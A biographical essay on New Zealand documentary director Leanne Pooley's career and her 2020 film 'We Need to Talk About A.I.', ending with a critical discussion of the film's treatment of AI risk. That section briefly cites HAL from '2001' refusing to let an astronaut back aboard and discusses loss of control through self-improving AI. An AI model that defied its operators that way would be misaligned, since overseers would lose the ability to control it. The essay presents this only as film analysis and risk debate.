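# Leanne Pooley: the documentary director and the route to a film about artificial intelligence

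## Who is Leanne Pooley, and how did Pooley learn to make documentaries?

Leanne Pooley is a Canadian-born documentary director and producer who has spent most of her career in New Zealand. Her best-known films are *The Topp Twins: Untouchable Girls* (2009), a portrait of two yodelling comedians; *Beyond the Edge* (2013), about Edmund Hillary's ascent of Everest; and *25 April* (2015), an animated account of the Gallipoli campaign in the First World War. Her name comes up in discussions of the dangers of artificial intelligence because of her later feature documentary *We Need to Talk About A.I.* (2020), in which experts disagree about machines at least as capable as people.

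According to Spacific Films' *About Leanne Pooley Filmmaker*, the biography on her own company's website, that film is about "the existential risk and exponential benefits of Artificial General Intelligence". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can. An existential risk is a danger that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future. Pooley's published biographies mention no scientific training. Before taking up the subject, she had spent thirty years making documentaries for general audiences. A few were about science, and she made most of those during a period in British television that is now less well known than her other work.

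### Acting classes, a year at Ryerson and *First Hand*

Pooley grew up in Winnipeg. She had little formal training, and more of it was in acting than in filming. Spacific Films' *Filmography*, a list of credits and courses written partly in the first person, lists part-time classes at the Manitoba School of Performing Arts from 1980 to 1982 and a summer session at the American Academy of Dramatic Arts in 1982. In 1985 she was at Ryerson University in Toronto, on a three-year degree in radio and television arts that took 80 students from across Canada. She left after the first year because she was offered work in the film industry. The only later course listed is a one-week directors' workshop at the Sundance Institute in 1996, which was also about drama. Joan Darling, a director and acting coach, ran it for 30 directors from around the world. By then Pooley had been directing for the BBC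 for three years.

Pooley learned to make documentaries mostly on the job. She moved to New Zealand in 1985 and found work in television there, according to *Leanne Pooley*, a profile on NZ On Screen, an online archive of the country's film and television. The New Zealand Arts Foundation's *Leanne Pooley ONZM* dates her directing debut to 1990, on *First Hand*, a documentary series for the state broadcaster, TVNZ.

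*First Hand* was an unusual place for Pooley to start, because its producer, Richard Thomas, proposed that new directors do much of the filming themselves on consumer video cameras. He believed that documentaries would benefit from much smaller crews. NZ On Screen's *First Hand* credits him with organising camera workshops for the directors and overcoming objections that such intimate, homemade-looking work would fall below broadcast standards. The hope was to catch "natural human behaviour", as NZ On Screen's page on a later episode puts it. One person with a small camera is easier to forget about than a crew, which matters for subjects such as prison chaplains, struggling farmers and mental health care, all of which Pooley's episodes covered.

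Pooley dates her work on the series to 1990–92, but NZ On Screen dates the series itself to 1992–96. Perhaps shooting began well before the broadcasts. An episode by another first-time director, Peta Carey, aired on 26 April 1992, according to *FIRST HAND*, a catalogue entry from the audiovisual archive Ngā Taonga. Pooley left for England that year.

### British television and the science programmes

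She stayed in Britain for about five years and worked for the BBC, ITV and Channel 4 as well as American networks. In words that NZ On Screen quotes, she "found herself as a filmmaker" there. She evidently kept working as she had on *First Hand*, since Spacific Films lists her as both director (or co-director) and camera operator on all three of her 1993 credits. From 1994 it lists her as director, and sometimes also producer, but no longer as camera operator.

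In 1993 Pooley co-directed two films about organ transplants for the BBC documentary strand *40 Minutes*, both produced by Mosaic. "Will They Ring" was about patients waiting for transplants, and "A Change of Heart" was about using pigs' organs in human patients, one proposed answer to the shortage of organs. The following year she directed *Brave New World*, a Channel 4 film on what genetic research might mean for reproductive technology. She also directed four episodes of *Big Science*, a weekly BBC series that she describes as exploring the moral, ethical and philosophical implications of modern science.

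These credits appear in Pooley's own filmography, which is good evidence but not independent. Two outside records describe *Big Science*, though neither names a director. Ravensbourne's *Big Science (1994)*, an archive entry on the title sequence, describes the presenter David Malone taking an irreverent look at big ideas in science. Wellcome Collection's *Big science* catalogues a half-hour edition from August 1995, made by Wall to Wall, the company Pooley names. In it, Malone asked what happens to scientific ideas once they leave the laboratory, and one item considered whether insurers should see applicants' genetic information. This edition falls outside the year Pooley gives for her own four, but it suggests that the series gave at least as much attention to how people would use discoveries as to the discoveries themselves.

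That also describes fairly well what *We Need to Talk About A.I.* later took on. But only four of the eleven titles she made in Britain were science programmes. In the same years she directed a six-part series inside a regional television newsroom (*Deadline*), a film about people's relations with their in-laws, and an episode of the nature series *Eyewitness* called "Pond & River". She also made two films about the Vatican. These were jobs in a busy industry and aren't evidence of a settled interest in technology, but by 1994 she had already had to make arguments about genetics and transplant medicine clear to viewers with no background in either.

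Pooley describes two of her British films as docudramas: "The Silent Export" (1995), on Irish women who travelled to England for abortions, and "Papabile" (1997), on how the Catholic Church elects a pope. Docudramas rely on actors re-enacting real events. A director has few other ways to show a conclave, which takes place behind locked doors. Films like these make Pooley's drama training look less odd for a documentary maker.

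### Spacific Films

Pooley then returned to New Zealand and set up a production company, Spacific Films, in Auckland. The year is uncertain. The New Zealand Arts Foundation puts both the return and the company in 1997, and Spacific Films' *Leanne Pooley*, the home page of Pooley's own website, also gives 1997 for the company. NZ On Screen puts the return in 1997 and the company in 1998. The biography page of Pooley's website puts both in 1999, which is the hardest date to believe because the company's first production won a prize that year.

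That production was *Relative Guilt*, a film about the family of David Tamihere, whom a New Zealand court had convicted of murder. Pooley was interested in the abuse that his relatives suffered through guilt by association. It is typical of her to approach a notorious case through people whom the news had mostly treated as background.

Pooley also produced other people's films, including *Kiwi Buddha* (2000), Peta Carey's portrait of a Buddhist high lama. Carey had been a fellow novice on *First Hand*. From 2001 to 2004 Pooley lectured in documentary at the University of Auckland, but her main work was directing and producing her own films. The awards below come from Spacific Films and NZ On Screen, which give different dates in a few cases.

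| Film | Awards won | Nominations |
|---|---|---|
| *Relative Guilt* (1999) | Best Documentary, Qantas Media Awards 1999 | None listed |
| *Haunting Douglas* (2003) | Best Director and Best Editor, NZ Screen Awards 2005; Best Documentary, Reel Dance Awards, Sydney (2004 or 2005) | Best Documentary, NZ Screen Awards 2005; Golden Gate Awards, San Francisco 2004 |
| *The Promise* (2005) | Best Documentary and Best Camera, NZ Screen Awards 2006; Special Mention, DocNZ festival (2005 or 2006) | Best Director, NZ Screen Awards 2006 |
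| *Try Revolution* (2006) | None listed | Best Documentary, NZ Screen Awards and NZ Television Awards 2007 |
| *Being Billy Apple* (2007) | None listed | None listed |

### Portraits, and an exception for a cause

Pooley has consistently said that a good documentary needs the same things as a good fiction film. NZ On Screen reports her asking for "characters that you identify with" and for a story that shifts in tone and pace. In Loading Docs' *Documentary Q&A Leanne Pooley*, she lists a strong story, interesting characters, plot, themes "and maybe, a little truth". The last item is presumably a joke, but she does put story first. In a 2009 *Topp Twins* interview with the film site Flicks, she said that she sees herself as a storyteller and that it makes no difference whether the story is about the Topp Twins or the Pope.

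One problem with this approach is that real people have their own ideas about what their story is. The clearest case is *Haunting Douglas*, Pooley's first feature-length documentary, about the New Zealand dancer and choreographer Douglas Wright. Pooley had long wanted to make a film about what it means to be an artist. Ronnie Scheib, who reviewed the film for *Variety* in 2004, saw a tension between Wright, who wanted it to show his dances, and Pooley, who wanted it to show his life.

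Wright wanted the audience to look at his work and leave his life alone, but the film would probably have been worse if either he or Pooley had got their way entirely. A record of the dances alone would have given viewers new to modern dance nobody to identify with, while a biography that pushed the dances aside would have left out the reason for making a film about Wright. Scheib, quoted by NZ On Screen, says Pooley built the conflict into the film "savvily". This fits her own rule about character, because Wright's resistance reveals something about him, and showing it gives a fuller portrait than editing it out. It does leave Pooley with the final say over what the disagreement means, and Scheib's is a reviewer's reading, not Wright's own account. Years later, after Wright's death, Pooley said in a radio interview listed in RNZ's *Leanne Pooley* that he was a genius and suffered for it.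 If she is right, his life and his art could not be treated as separate subjects.

*The Promise* covers the public controversy over assisted dying by following Lesley Martin, a euthanasia campaigner who was convicted of attempting to murder her mother and sent to prison. Pooley does not normally like what she calls "topic" films, which are built around an issue rather than a person. According to NZ On Screen, she made this one because she was fascinated by people who would "sacrifice everything for a cause".

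Much of Pooley's British work looks like the topic films she dislikes, at least from the one-line descriptions, which mention pig organs, reproductive genetics and abortion. Television strands commission films by subject, and a young director takes the work available. She told Loading Docs that documentary, perhaps uniquely among the arts, makes room for exploring issues and sometimes for changing something. She seems to object only to building a film around an issue without a person through whom to tell it, and she has been willing to make exceptions.

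She came close to breaking it with *Try Revolution*, about the 1981 tour of New Zealand by the Springboks, South Africa's national rugby team, and the tour's effect in South Africa. The story isn't built around one person's life. Pooley's filmography gives a stronger version of the thesis, that rugby helped to bring down apartheid, and lists Archbishop Desmond Tutu among those who appear. Pooley said she made the film out of curiosity. She told the *Listener* in 2006, in a remark that NZ On Screen reprints, that a filmmaker is in the end "a paid curious person".

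Curiosity could lead Pooley to almost any subject, so she had a second test. In an interview quoted by the arts website The Big Idea, she gave her criteria as "is it a great story and will it resonate with the world". International appeal mattered partly for practical reasons, since New Zealand is a small market. *Haunting Douglas* had Australian and Finnish broadcasters attached, *The Promise* had Canadian, American and Taiwanese ones, and *Try Revolution* aired in South Africa and Australia.

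In *Being Billy Apple*, the last of these films, Pooley returned to artists as a subject. Apple was a New Zealand conceptual artist who had worked alongside Andy Warhol and David Hockney, and who trademarked his own name. Pooley calls him "a living work of art". She was unlikely to have the same quarrel with Apple that she had with Wright, because Apple had made his identity into his work, so a film about his life was also a film about his art.

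## Which films made Pooley's name, and what honours followed?

Pooley's reputation rests mainly on three feature documentaries released between 2009 and 2015. Their subjects were a pair of entertainers who had been performing for about thirty years, the first ascent of Everest, and the Gallipoli campaign. New Zealanders already knew all three subjects well, so Pooley had to find a new way to tell each story. She also wanted to reach foreign audiences, most of whom had never heard of the entertainers.

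### *The Topp Twins: Untouchable Girls*

Jools and Lynda Topp are lesbian twins from a Waikato farm who sing country songs, yodel and play comic characters such as Ken and Ken, two farmers who spend a lot of time in the pub. They began as buskers and political radicals, and by 2009 they were a national institution. Russell Baillie, who reviewed the film for the NZ Herald, wondered what was left to know about them. He found that they rarely analysed themselves on camera, and they often gave interviews in character.

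Pooley built the film around a concert the twins gave for family and friends. When they tell a story on stage, she cuts away to archive footage that illustrates it. The twins can explain their lives by entertaining a crowd, which is what they do best, and other people do most of the reflecting. Her interviewees include the twins' parents, the British singer Billy Bragg and Helen Clark, a former prime minister.

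The stage stories also lead into politics, because the twins had joined many of the big protests of their time. During the 1981 Springbok tour, the subject of Pooley's *Try Revolution*, they were among the protesters who invaded the rugby pitch in Hamilton. Years later they returned to the same ground as Ken and Ken to perform a comedy curtain-raiser. They also campaigned against nuclear weapons and for Māori land rights and homosexual law reform. Pooley told NZ On Screen that the twins had taken part in every really important social change of the previous 30 years and in some cases "provided a soundtrack".

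The New Zealand Film Commission's *Topp Twins Untouchable Girls Presskit April 2010* (2010) goes further and promises 50 years of history and "the foundation of a national identity". That is publicity, but according to Screen Daily's *The Topp Twins*, Clark also claims in the film that the twins' popularity did a lot to get the homosexual law reform bill through Parliament. That would be hard to test. Baillie picked out a more modest remark by Rosie Horton, an Auckland philanthropist, who recalled that she had often first heard about the issues of those years from the Topps. I find this easier to believe because it concerns only Horton herself.

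In September 2009 the film won the People's Choice award for documentary at the Toronto International Film Festival (TIFF). Audiences vote on the award, and the festival was giving it for documentaries for the first time. The film beat others including Michael Moore's *Capitalism: A Love Story*. It won more prizes over the next year, most of them in the United States. The New Zealand Arts Foundation counts 21 international awards, while *Untouchable girls, 2009*, an entry in the government's online encyclopedia Te Ara, gives the total as more than 20 "national and international" ones. NZ On Screen lists 21, including a New Zealand prize for the best feature film with a budget under $1 million, so "more than 20" is right if it includes that prize. Seven of the 21 were audience awards.

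The sources disagree more about the New Zealand box office. NZ On Screen gives NZ$1.85 million, and the Arts Foundation nearly $2 million. Star Observer's *In touch with the untouchable girls* reported over $2 million when the film opened in Australia, as did Adam Coleman in the trade magazine *Inside Film*. The best figure is probably $1.82 million, from a list of the country's top 20 films by the New Zealand Film Commission (2025), the state funding agency. The higher figures may simply have been rounded up.

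The difference affects the Arts Foundation's claim that the film is the most successful New Zealand documentary of all time. The Film Commission's list puts *Chasing Great* (2016), about the rugby captain Richie McCaw, ahead by less than $9,000. If NZ On Screen's figure is right, the Topps' film is still ahead, and adjusting for inflation would put it ahead on either figure. But Arani Cuthbert, who produced the Topps' film on a budget of $935,000, told Coleman during the Australian release that it had not yet earned that back. Box-office figures count ticket sales before cinemas and distributors take their share.

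Critics mostly loved the film, and those with doubts thought Pooley was too fond of her subjects. A review from the American public radio network NPR, published by KQED as *An 'Untouchable' Sister Act, Affectionately Drawn*, calls it an entertaining concert film "but not an incisive character study". A collaborator mentions that the sisters sometimes fight bitterly, but the film never shows this, and Pooley gives no time to anyone who dislikes them. The reviewer was wrong to say that she interviewed only parents, partners and colleagues, since Clark is none of these. But the criticism about detractors is fair, and it matters more because the film is also meant as history. The rugby tour and law reform divided New Zealand, and a viewer who meets only admirers can't tell how the twins won over anybody else.

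Baillie gave the film four stars but had a similar reservation about the concert. He thought it was a "solid framing device" but cosy, with less spontaneous energy than the older footage of the twins in front of strangers. Pooley and the twins seem to have had little to disagree about, whereas in *Haunting Douglas* she had made her disagreement with her subject part of the film.

### *Shackleton's Captain* and *Beyond the Edge*

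Pooley then moved into dramatised history with *Shackleton's Captain* (2012), a television film about Frank Worsley. Worsley was the New Zealand sailor who navigated a lifeboat across 800 miles of ocean to get help for Ernest Shackleton's stranded Antarctic expedition. NZ On Screen reports that the project attracted her as her first "big epic, dramatised action film". She wrote it with Tim Woodhouse, her regular editor, and the film received two nominations at that year's New Zealand Television Awards. Pooley later told HeyUGuys, a British film site, that it had been "good training" for *Beyond the Edge*.

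*Beyond the Edge* is about the 1953 British expedition on which Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay became the first people to reach the summit of Everest. Matthew Metcalfe produced it. In Flicks' *Leanne Pooley and Chad Moffitt from 'Beyond the Edge'*, Pooley said that everyone knows how the story ends, so the film "has to be about the journey". She wanted viewers to feel how uncertain the climb had been. The first American to reach the summit told her that the rock step just below it had looked hard, but he knew it was possible because Hillary had climbed it. But Hillary hadn't known what was round the next bend, or whether he would have a brain haemorrhage at the top. The film's title refers to going beyond what people understood to be possible.

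The expedition left more film and photographs than Pooley could use, but she told HeyUGuys that the photographs stopped after the South Col, the high pass from which climbers set out for the summit. This is a slight exaggeration, because Hillary took a famous picture of Tenzing at the top, but no camera crew followed the two men up. She filled the gap with re-enactments. She could not afford 80 minutes of drama, and she also thought that pictures of the real people in the real place would make the new scenes more credible.

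The old and new material had to match so well that viewers would not keep wondering which was which. The actors have no dialogue, and the story comes from recordings of Hillary and other mountaineers. Pooley also kept interviewees off screen because she didn't want to take the audience off the mountain. Chad Moffitt, who plays Hillary, got his audition by sending in a picture of the five-dollar note, which has Hillary's face on it.

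Pooley filmed the actors in New Zealand's Southern Alps, which the crew reached by helicopter, and on a set with a green screen. A separate crew then went to Everest with the climber and cameraman Mark Whetu, who carried 40 pages of storyboards showing the shots she still needed. She stayed behind, saying she would have been a liability. The film is in 3D, which she used to draw viewers into the landscape rather than throw things at them. "I didn't want it to feel like a ride," she says in SBS's *Beyond the Edge 3D*.

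When the footage is blended this closely, viewers who can't tell 1953 from 2013 can't tell evidence from reconstruction either. That seems a small problem here, because the main events of the climb aren't in doubt. Pooley deliberately avoided focusing on the old argument over which man stepped onto the summit first, though she did tell the story from Hillary's point of view. Metcalfe avoided seeking much foreign money so that the film could stay, in Pooley's words, "pretty unashamedly New Zealand". She worried about how Tenzing's son Norbu would take it, but says he was deeply moved.

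*Beyond the Edge* was second runner-up for the People's Choice documentary award at TIFF in 2013, placing third behind Jehane Noujaim's *The Square*, which won, and Alanis Obomsawin's *Hi-Ho Mistahey!*, the first runner-up. Eye For Film's *12 Years A Slave the People's Choice* (2013) and Digital Hit's *38th Toronto International Film Festival Coverage* (2013) both report these results. The New Zealand Film Commission lists the film only as "Runner-up", and Pooley used the same word to Flicks.

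The film took $273,889 in New Zealand over its opening weekend that October. According to the New Zealand Film Commission, this remained the record for a documentary until 2016. Pooley won the 2013 New Zealand film award for best documentary director. The film also won the audience award at the Trento festival in Italy and the prize for best 3D film at Camerimage, a Polish cinematography festival.

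The *Toronto Star* called the film "gorgeous", but Funerals & Snakes, a Wellington review blog, thought its title limp and the film sometimes "a bit bloodless". That may be partly because the actors never speak, so they have few ways to show what a character feels. Pooley had wanted people to see Hillary as an ordinary, insecure man. He was so shy that he had his future mother-in-law propose for him, but Pooley told SBS that she couldn't find a way to get that into the film.

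### *25 April*

On 25 April 1915, Australian and New Zealand troops landed on Turkey's Gallipoli peninsula as part of an Allied attempt to open a sea route to Constantinople. The campaign failed after eight months and heavy losses, and both countries now mark the date as Anzac Day. By 2015, many documentaries had covered the campaign, and no one who had been there was alive to interview.

The idea of using animation came from Metcalfe. Pooley says in Santa Barbara Independent's *25 April* (2016) that he approached her with it, and Heeney (2015), in *TIFF15*, reports that he had settled on it before she joined. Pooley took the job because of the animation. In Animation Magazine's *Drawing the Battle Lines* (2016), she says that she wouldn't have been interested "had it NOT been animated". She and Metcalfe both admired *Waltz With Bashir*, an Israeli animated documentary about the 1982 Lebanon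 war.

Animation attracted her because it could show what people felt, using images that she thought would look "naff" in live action. In some scenes blood turns into poppies, the flower of remembrance for the war dead. NZ On Screen quotes her as saying that animation also let her tell the story in a more "palatable" way. The poppies, for example, convey the killing without showing wounds. Another sequence shows body lice having a party. Pooley used such images sparingly to preserve their force, and kept other scenes close to the surviving photographs and footage.

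The interviews took longer to construct. Pooley and a team of researchers spent most of a year reading hundreds of diaries, letters and memoirs. They looked for people who between them could cover all eight months and who wrote about their feelings as well as events, and they chose six. NZ On Screen calls them six soldiers, but the cast list in the New Zealand Film Commission's *25 April* includes Muriel Wakeford, a nurse.

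Pooley and Woodhouse then turned the written accounts into interviews, keeping close to the original words. She cast six actors and questioned them as she would the subjects of any documentary. She filmed about six hours and cut it to something like a 90-minute radio documentary. The actors then performed the selected parts again in a motion-capture rig, which recorded their facial movements so the animators could transfer them to computer-generated characters. Pooley wanted the emotion to come from a performer, not from an animator adding expressions afterwards.

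The team animated the war scenes only after that. They storyboarded every frame first because animation was too expensive to throw away, and they discarded only four or five minutes of it. Flux Animation Studios in Auckland did the animation, and the comic-book artist Colin Wilson designed the faces. The whole film took less than two years to make.

In an early trailer for the animated film *25 April*, the speakers were old people looking back from the present day, as they would be in most war documentaries. Pooley moved the interviews to about 1920, when the speakers were still young, which no live-action documentary could have done. She did this partly because she hoped to reach young New Zealanders. She also kept the talking heads that she had banned from *Beyond the Edge*, her Everest film. That film had real footage to remind viewers that it was a documentary, and she thought the audience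 for an animated one needed something familiar.

None of these interviews took place. The words come from the record, but the questions and the tone of voice do not, and a diary entry written in a trench is presented as a memory from a few years later. Pooley's defence is that the word "documentary" lets an audience relax, knowing that the events happened, and the film opens with a statement that it is true. She told Heeney about a test viewer who found it a cliché that the Māori unit performed a haka. The unit did perform one, so it stayed in. Her argument justifies including the events, but it doesn't quite cover the expressions on the speakers' faces, which belong to actors.

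Reviewers tended to prefer the stranger images. Exclaim!'s review called *25 April* "particularly visionary" but found the computer animation "a tad rudimentary" in some of the realistic action scenes. Screen Daily's reviewer also thought the film worked best when it was experimental, and said it added little to what people already knew about Gallipoli. The same reviewer felt that the animators' ambitions sometimes exceeded their budget, citing the motion-captured interviews. That is a serious criticism, because Pooley told Heeney she didn't think the film would have worked without motion capture. Graeme Tuckett, writing for the New Zealand news site Stuff, gave the film two and a half stars and objected that it lacked context and did not focus on any Ottoman soldiers.

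The film premiered at TIFF in 2015 and was one of nine features in competition the following year at Annecy, the leading animation festival. The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences' *27 Animated Features Submitted for 2016 Oscar Race* lists it as a submission, not a nominee, for the 89th Academy Awards, held in February 2017 for films of 2016. To be eligible, a film also needed a cinema run in the Los Angeles area, and Cartoon Brew's *'25 April' Opens Tomorrow in L.A. To Qualify For Academy Awards* announced a week of screenings in Encino.

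*25 April* was not nominated for the animated feature Oscar. RNZ's *Drawing on success* (2016) says that it was the first New Zealand film "to be nominated in the category", but the article appeared on 30 November 2016, almost two months before the Academy announced any nominees. *25 April makes the long list for Oscars* (2016), from WIFT NZ, an association of women in film and television, calls the 27 films the "long list", which is fair as long as readers understand that nobody had yet voted to narrow the field. According to Spacific Films' *25 April in the hunt for an Oscar*, the film was the first from New Zealand to qualify for the award and the only one of the 27 that a woman had directed alone.

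### Personal honours

The Arts Foundation made Pooley an Arts Laureate in 2011, with a $50,000 grant towards her future work. Of the three films, only *Untouchable Girls* had come out by then. She became an Officer of the New Zealand Order of Merit in the New Year honours of 1 January 2017. Spacific Films says the honour was for services to documentary filmmaking.

Later in 2017 the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences, which awards the Oscars, invited her to join. The Arts Foundation says the invitation recognised her work on all three films, and that she was the first documentary filmmaker from New Zealand to accept one.

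## How did Pooley come to make a film about AI, and what does Pooley say about it?

*We Need to Talk About A.I.* was Pooley's third feature with the producer Matthew Metcalfe, after *Beyond the Edge* and *25 April*. It is not clear which of them suggested the subject, or why. Neither Pooley's nor Metcalfe's page on the film covers this, and no known interview with her does either. Metcalfe brought her the idea for *25 April*, so he may have suggested this film too, but that is a guess.

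### Making and releasing the film

Metcalfe had made films about ideas as well as people. According to NZ On Screen's *Matthew Metcalfe*, he studied commerce and applied mathematics, and produced several television programmes on military subjects before he worked with Pooley. He was also a producer on *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, the film of Thomas Piketty's book about wealth and inequality.

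The AI project probably existed by 2017, because the film's Apple TV page, *We Need to Talk About A.I*, has a copyright notice from that year in the name of GFC (A.I.) Limited. Producers often set up a separate company for each film. The notice doesn't show when Pooley joined or when filming started, but it suggests that she and Metcalfe moved on to AI fairly soon after the Oscar campaign for *25 April*.

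Tim Woodhouse, Pooley's regular editor and sometimes co-writer, edited the AI film, but Spacific Films' *We Need To Talk About Ai* credits only her as writer. GFC Films' *We Need to Talk About A.I*, the producer's page, lists three cinematographers and Fraser Brown as executive producer. Sean Donnelly, a New Zealand musician who records as SJD, composed the score.

The sources disagree about who produced the film. The New Zealand Film Commission lists GFC as the production company, while the Danish Film Institute's *We Need to Talk About A.I* lists Universal Pictures. Pooley's biography says she made it for both. The simplest explanation is that GFC made the film and Universal helped pay for it, distributed it, or both. The Commission also supported it through New Zealand's screen production grant. That grant is based on what a production spends in the country, so it is weak evidence of whether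 the Commission agreed with the film's argument.

The AI film has an American narrator and mostly overseas interviewees, unlike *Beyond the Edge*, which was deliberately local. Apple sells the AI film with subtitles in ten languages besides English. It easily meets Pooley's old test of whether a story will "resonate with the world".

The film came out online in April 2020 because the Covid-19 pandemic had closed cinemas. The Danish Film Institute lists its Danish release date as 6 April. NZ On Screen's *We Need to Talk about A.I* dates the film to 2021, but the same page quotes reviews from May and June 2020, so the earlier year must be right. ChatGPT, the chatbot that made AI an everyday subject for most people, was released more than two years later.

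### What the film contains

Pooley dislikes topic films, but her film about AI is one, with no central person whose life the audience can follow. She also had no footage of the main event, because artificial general intelligence did not exist in 2020. She had likewise had no footage of the last stage of the Everest climb.

Pooley's film about AI borrows from the cinema. Jeffrey Sanzel, who reviewed it for TBR News Media, a group of local newspapers on Long Island, counted dozens of clips from news broadcasts and nearly a century of science fiction. Keir Dullea, who played the astronaut Dave Bowman in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), narrates the film and sometimes appears on screen, walking through crowded streets. In *2001*, a computer called HAL refuses to let Bowman back into his spaceship, and Pooley uses HAL as the main example of what people fear from AI.

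The interviewees complain repeatedly that Hollywood has "hijacked" the discussion by teaching the public to expect a robot rebellion. Yet Pooley's film is full of Hollywood's robots, and its narrator is famous for arguing with one of them, HAL. She may have wanted to bring the fear into the open before examining it. But unlike her Everest re-enactments, which depicted real events, these clips show events that screenwriters made up. Viewers could easily remember HAL better than the interviewees' reasons for thinking HAL misleading.

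The nearest thing to a character is BabyX, a computer simulation of a toddler. Pooley interviews Mark Sagar, the Auckland engineer who led its development, and keeps returning to scenes of people teaching it, which Sanzel found "both fascinating and chilling". He wrote that BabyX almost seems human and appears to be learning. The choice makes sense for a director who wants characters, since a chess program has no face to film. But a convincing face is mainly evidence of good animation. Viewers can learn very little from it about how close anyone is to building a machine that can reason as well as a person, and a program with no face might be much closer.

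The human cast is large. The New Zealand Film Commission's description names the physicist Max Tegmark, the neuroscientist and philosopher Sam Harris, and James Cameron, who directed *The Terminator*. IMDb also lists the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, and Mary Cummings, who ran a Duke University laboratory that studied how people work with autonomous machines. Apple TV lists the philosopher David Chalmers, and Cinema Clock's page for *We Need to Talk About A.I* lists the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

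Apple TV also lists a David Malone. If he is the presenter of *Big Science*, Pooley was working again with a colleague from her British years after more than two decades.

### Where the experts disagree

Sanzel writes that the scientists mostly agree at first that Hollywood has misrepresented AI, but that their views on its dangers diverge widely as the film goes on. He does not say who holds which view.

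One disagreement is about whether a machine could make itself smarter by reprogramming itself, and how quickly. The argument for rapid change is that if an AI system became better than its human designers at designing AI, it could build a better successor, which would be better still at building the next one. Progress would no longer depend on how fast people can work. Many people who worry about superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best human minds in almost every field, think it could arrive this way.

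GFC Films' synopsis says that computers will soon be able to program themselves and will then create smarter AI "at an exponential pace". Even if the first part is right, the pace could be different. Progress is exponential only if each generation improves on the last by about the same proportion in about the same time. If improvements get harder to find, progress could slow down even with machines doing all the work. If each generation also works faster than the one before, progress could be quicker than exponential. The synopsis doesn't discuss these possibilities. According to Sanzel, the film itself leaves open whether the change would be gradual or exponential.

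The film also spends much time on consciousness. Pooley reaches it through self-driving cars and the trolley problem, a philosophers' puzzle about whether to divert a runaway tram so that it kills one person instead of several. A car might face a similar choice in a crash. Sanzel concludes from this that a machine would have to be conscious to decide, but engineers could give a car a rule for such cases, good or bad, and the car could apply it without being aware of anything. A machine could also be dangerous without being conscious. Consciousness matters much more to the film's questions about whether machines could have rights and whether owning a conscious one would be a form of slavery.

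The interviewees come closest to agreeing on the danger posed by people. Sanzel says they all fear that somebody will use AI for evil or at least harmful purposes. Pooley illustrates this with a quick montage of demagogues, which Sanzel calls unsubtle. The interviewees expect greed to drive AI if corporations control it, and its purpose to be killing if armed forces do. They hope for regulation but doubt it will come. They say there is only one chance to get AI right, and that developing it safely matters more than developing it first.

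Misuse and loss of control are different dangers, and they need different remedies. Keeping AI away from a dictator doesn't help well-meaning owners control their own system, and a dictator could still misuse a system that obeys perfectly. Because the film moves at what Sanzel calls "a breakneck pace", viewers can easily merge the two dangers into one general worry.

### The publicity and Pooley's own view

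The film's publicity makes stronger claims than its interviewees do. In its description of the film, the New Zealand Film Commission says that superintelligence is becoming more likely every day and would be "the single biggest threat to humanity that has ever existed". Pooley's website repeats the passage almost word for word. Since the same text appears in several places, it is probably stock copy from the producer or distributor, so it is not good evidence of her considered opinion.

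Microsoft's online store has a different description of *We Need to Talk About A.I*, in which experts "clash" over whether the promise of exponential gain outweighs the existential risk. This description is closer to reviewers' accounts of the film and to the line in Pooley's biography about "existential risk and exponential benefits".

It still makes the disagreement look too simple. Someone can believe in both the benefits and the risk, and want to reduce the risk without giving up the benefits. The interviewees seem to mean roughly this when they say that arriving safely matters more than arriving first. People who agree with them can still disagree strongly about how much delay safety is worth.

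Pooley made her clearest public statement on AI on the AI Asia Pacific Institute's podcast, where she said that the conversation about AI is urgent however distant AGI is. That statement is more modest than the publicity. She did not predict when AGI would arrive, and her point does not depend on the experts in her film agreeing on a date.

The best argument for her view is that preparing takes time and nobody knows how much time there is. Suppose good laws and safety methods would take ten years to work out, and there is a 10% chance of AGI within ten years and a 20% chance within fifteen. Waiting five years to start would then double the chance of being caught unprepared, from 10% to 20%. The numbers are invented, but the reasoning holds whenever a delay adds noticeably to the risk and starting early takes little effort, and talking takes very little.

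Taken literally, though, "however distant" goes too far. If everyone knew that AGI was a century away and that preparing for it would take ten years, there would be no hurry. The urgency comes from not knowing the date, so a sceptic with good reasons to think AGI is very distant could reject the urgency. Not knowing the date isn't evidence that AGI is close, and it doesn't show that AGI would be dangerous, which needs a separate argument.

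Her argument is also a better case for conversation or research than for halting AI development. A small chance of disaster is enough to justify the first two, but a halt would mean giving up far more, including any later benefits. Even conversation and research can focus on the wrong technology. The examples Sanzel mentions include self-driving cars, robot surgery and Facebook's software for spotting users at risk of suicide, but six years later people were arguing mostly about language models. The film's questions about who controls and regulates AI have stayed more relevant than those examples.

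There is less time now than in 2020. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, said that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed development by a substantial amount. Jaffe and Sherburn reported in *TasteVal* (October 2026) that Claude Opus 5.5, a model from the company Anthropic, already chose experiments more efficiently than human experts on eight AI research tasks.

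### Reviews, and a later film on the same subject

The few available reviews were mostly favourable. Greg Wheeler of the website The Review Geek praised the film's "balanced perspective" and thought it was at its best when the experts "duel it out in separate interviews". Catriona Campbell, a Scottish specialist in how people use computers, liked the mix of interviews, graphics and old footage, and the score, which she called half menacing and half upbeat. She thought it created real urgency "without going totally doomster on us". NZ On Screen gives only short extracts from these two reviews, so they may leave out reservations. Sanzel, whose review is available at length, called the film "intriguing and occasionally alarmist". He thought it raised far more questions than it tried to answer, and that this was probably the point.

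Wheeler's "balanced" and Sanzel's "alarmist" can both be right. Wheeler was describing the range of opinions, and Sanzel's word fits the way the film presents them, with its speed, the "dry menace" of Dullea's narration and the demagogues. Wheeler's kind of balance also has a weakness, because experts interviewed separately can't answer each other. Pooley and Woodhouse created the debates between them through editing, and two people who seem to contradict each other may be talking about different machines or different decades. Cutting between them makes a lively argument, but it doesn't help viewers judge who has the better evidence.

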